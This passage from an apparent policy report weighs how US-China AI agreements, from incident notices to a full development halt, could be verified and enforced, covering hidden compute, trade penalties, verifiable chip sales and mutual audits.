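|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | A little secrecy | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Declared training runs | Secrecy about its plans | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Slower growth | Some of its speed | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Full halt | All progress beyond today's models | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

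If a country fails to report an incident, its rival is usually no worse off than it would have been without the agreement. Hiding a training run under an agreement to declare them is more serious, because the rival may have relied on the declarations and watched less carefully. But the rival was still free to keep training its own models.

Slower growth is easier to protect against cheaters than a full halt because honest developers keep advancing. Suppose the limit doubles every year, measured by the amount of training a model would need at today's efficiency. In the earlier example with threefold growth in efficiency, a cheater with 10 per cent of the fleet would need 32 months to overtake the honest developers, compared with 14 under a full halt. With 1 per cent, it would need about eight years instead of three. However, a limit is harder to verify than a ban.

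The result for a full halt depends heavily on how dangerous someone thinks the race is. If unrestrained development would probably end in catastrophe, the benefit of a halt is much greater than 100. At 5,000, the tolerable chance of a missed violation rises from 1 to 34 per cent. MIRI can therefore support a halt that might fail, while Dodge and Hochberg reject one, even if both sides agree about how many chips China could hide.

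Narrower agreements also have better political prospects. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but cooperation on the most dangerous risks possible. The Council on Foreign Relations essay, whose author worked on arms control with Russia, rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments as low. It still supports talks, but only on targeted subjects and combined with pressure.

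### Penalties and inducements

In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed threatening China with trade restrictions to bring it into a deal. The same restrictions could also punish China for breaking one. They would work best against violations that take a long time to benefit the cheater. Cutting off trade in the first months of a covert training run could make it unattractive to continue, especially if the project still needed foreign equipment. Cutting off trade after the run had finished would be much less effective, because the cheater would keep the model. If the model brought lasting military dominance, the deterrence threshold would be close to certainty, and no believable trade penalty would lower it much.

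The United States may also be using up the penalties it could threaten to impose on China for breaking a deal. Parekh reports that in November Washington and American AI companies moved to stop China from using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad, and training its models on American models' answers. China has less to lose from breaking a deal if it has already lost access to these. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, but presents a middle path as more likely. If officials trade the controls away for unrelated concessions, they will no longer be able to offer to relax them in an AI deal.

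American leverage will also decline. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over essential chip technology has a half-life of five to ten years. At that rate, a quarter to a half of it would remain after a decade. They conclude that the United States should use this period to hold China back. A treaty supporter could use the same estimates to argue for negotiating soon.

Offering China more chips would be a strong incentive, but it would also increase the number that China could hide. The United States could reduce this risk by selling only chips whose use it could verify. Baker and colleagues suggest that such verification could replace some blanket export bans and bring American companies more revenue. Their proposed security features still need a lot of work.

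In a 2025 essay, Salib and Simon Goldstein discussed another inducement, a joint laboratory. If both countries shared the best models, a secret project would gain less by matching them. But each government would have to give its rival valuable research methods, and might still suspect the other of keeping its best ideas for a project of its own.

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on a harsher penalty. Each country could destroy the other's AI compute, but would lose its own by doing so. A critic objected in July that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. Radar can warn both sides of a nuclear attack, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous. A government might also destroy a rival's AI compute for an unrelated reason, particularly if its own economy depended less on AI compute than its rival's did.

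*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States slow down first and offer China mutual audits. A short slowdown with a fixed end date would limit the damage if China refused, since the United States could resume with most of its lead intact. Audits could show whether China's declared laboratories had slowed down, but they would not rule out hidden laboratories.
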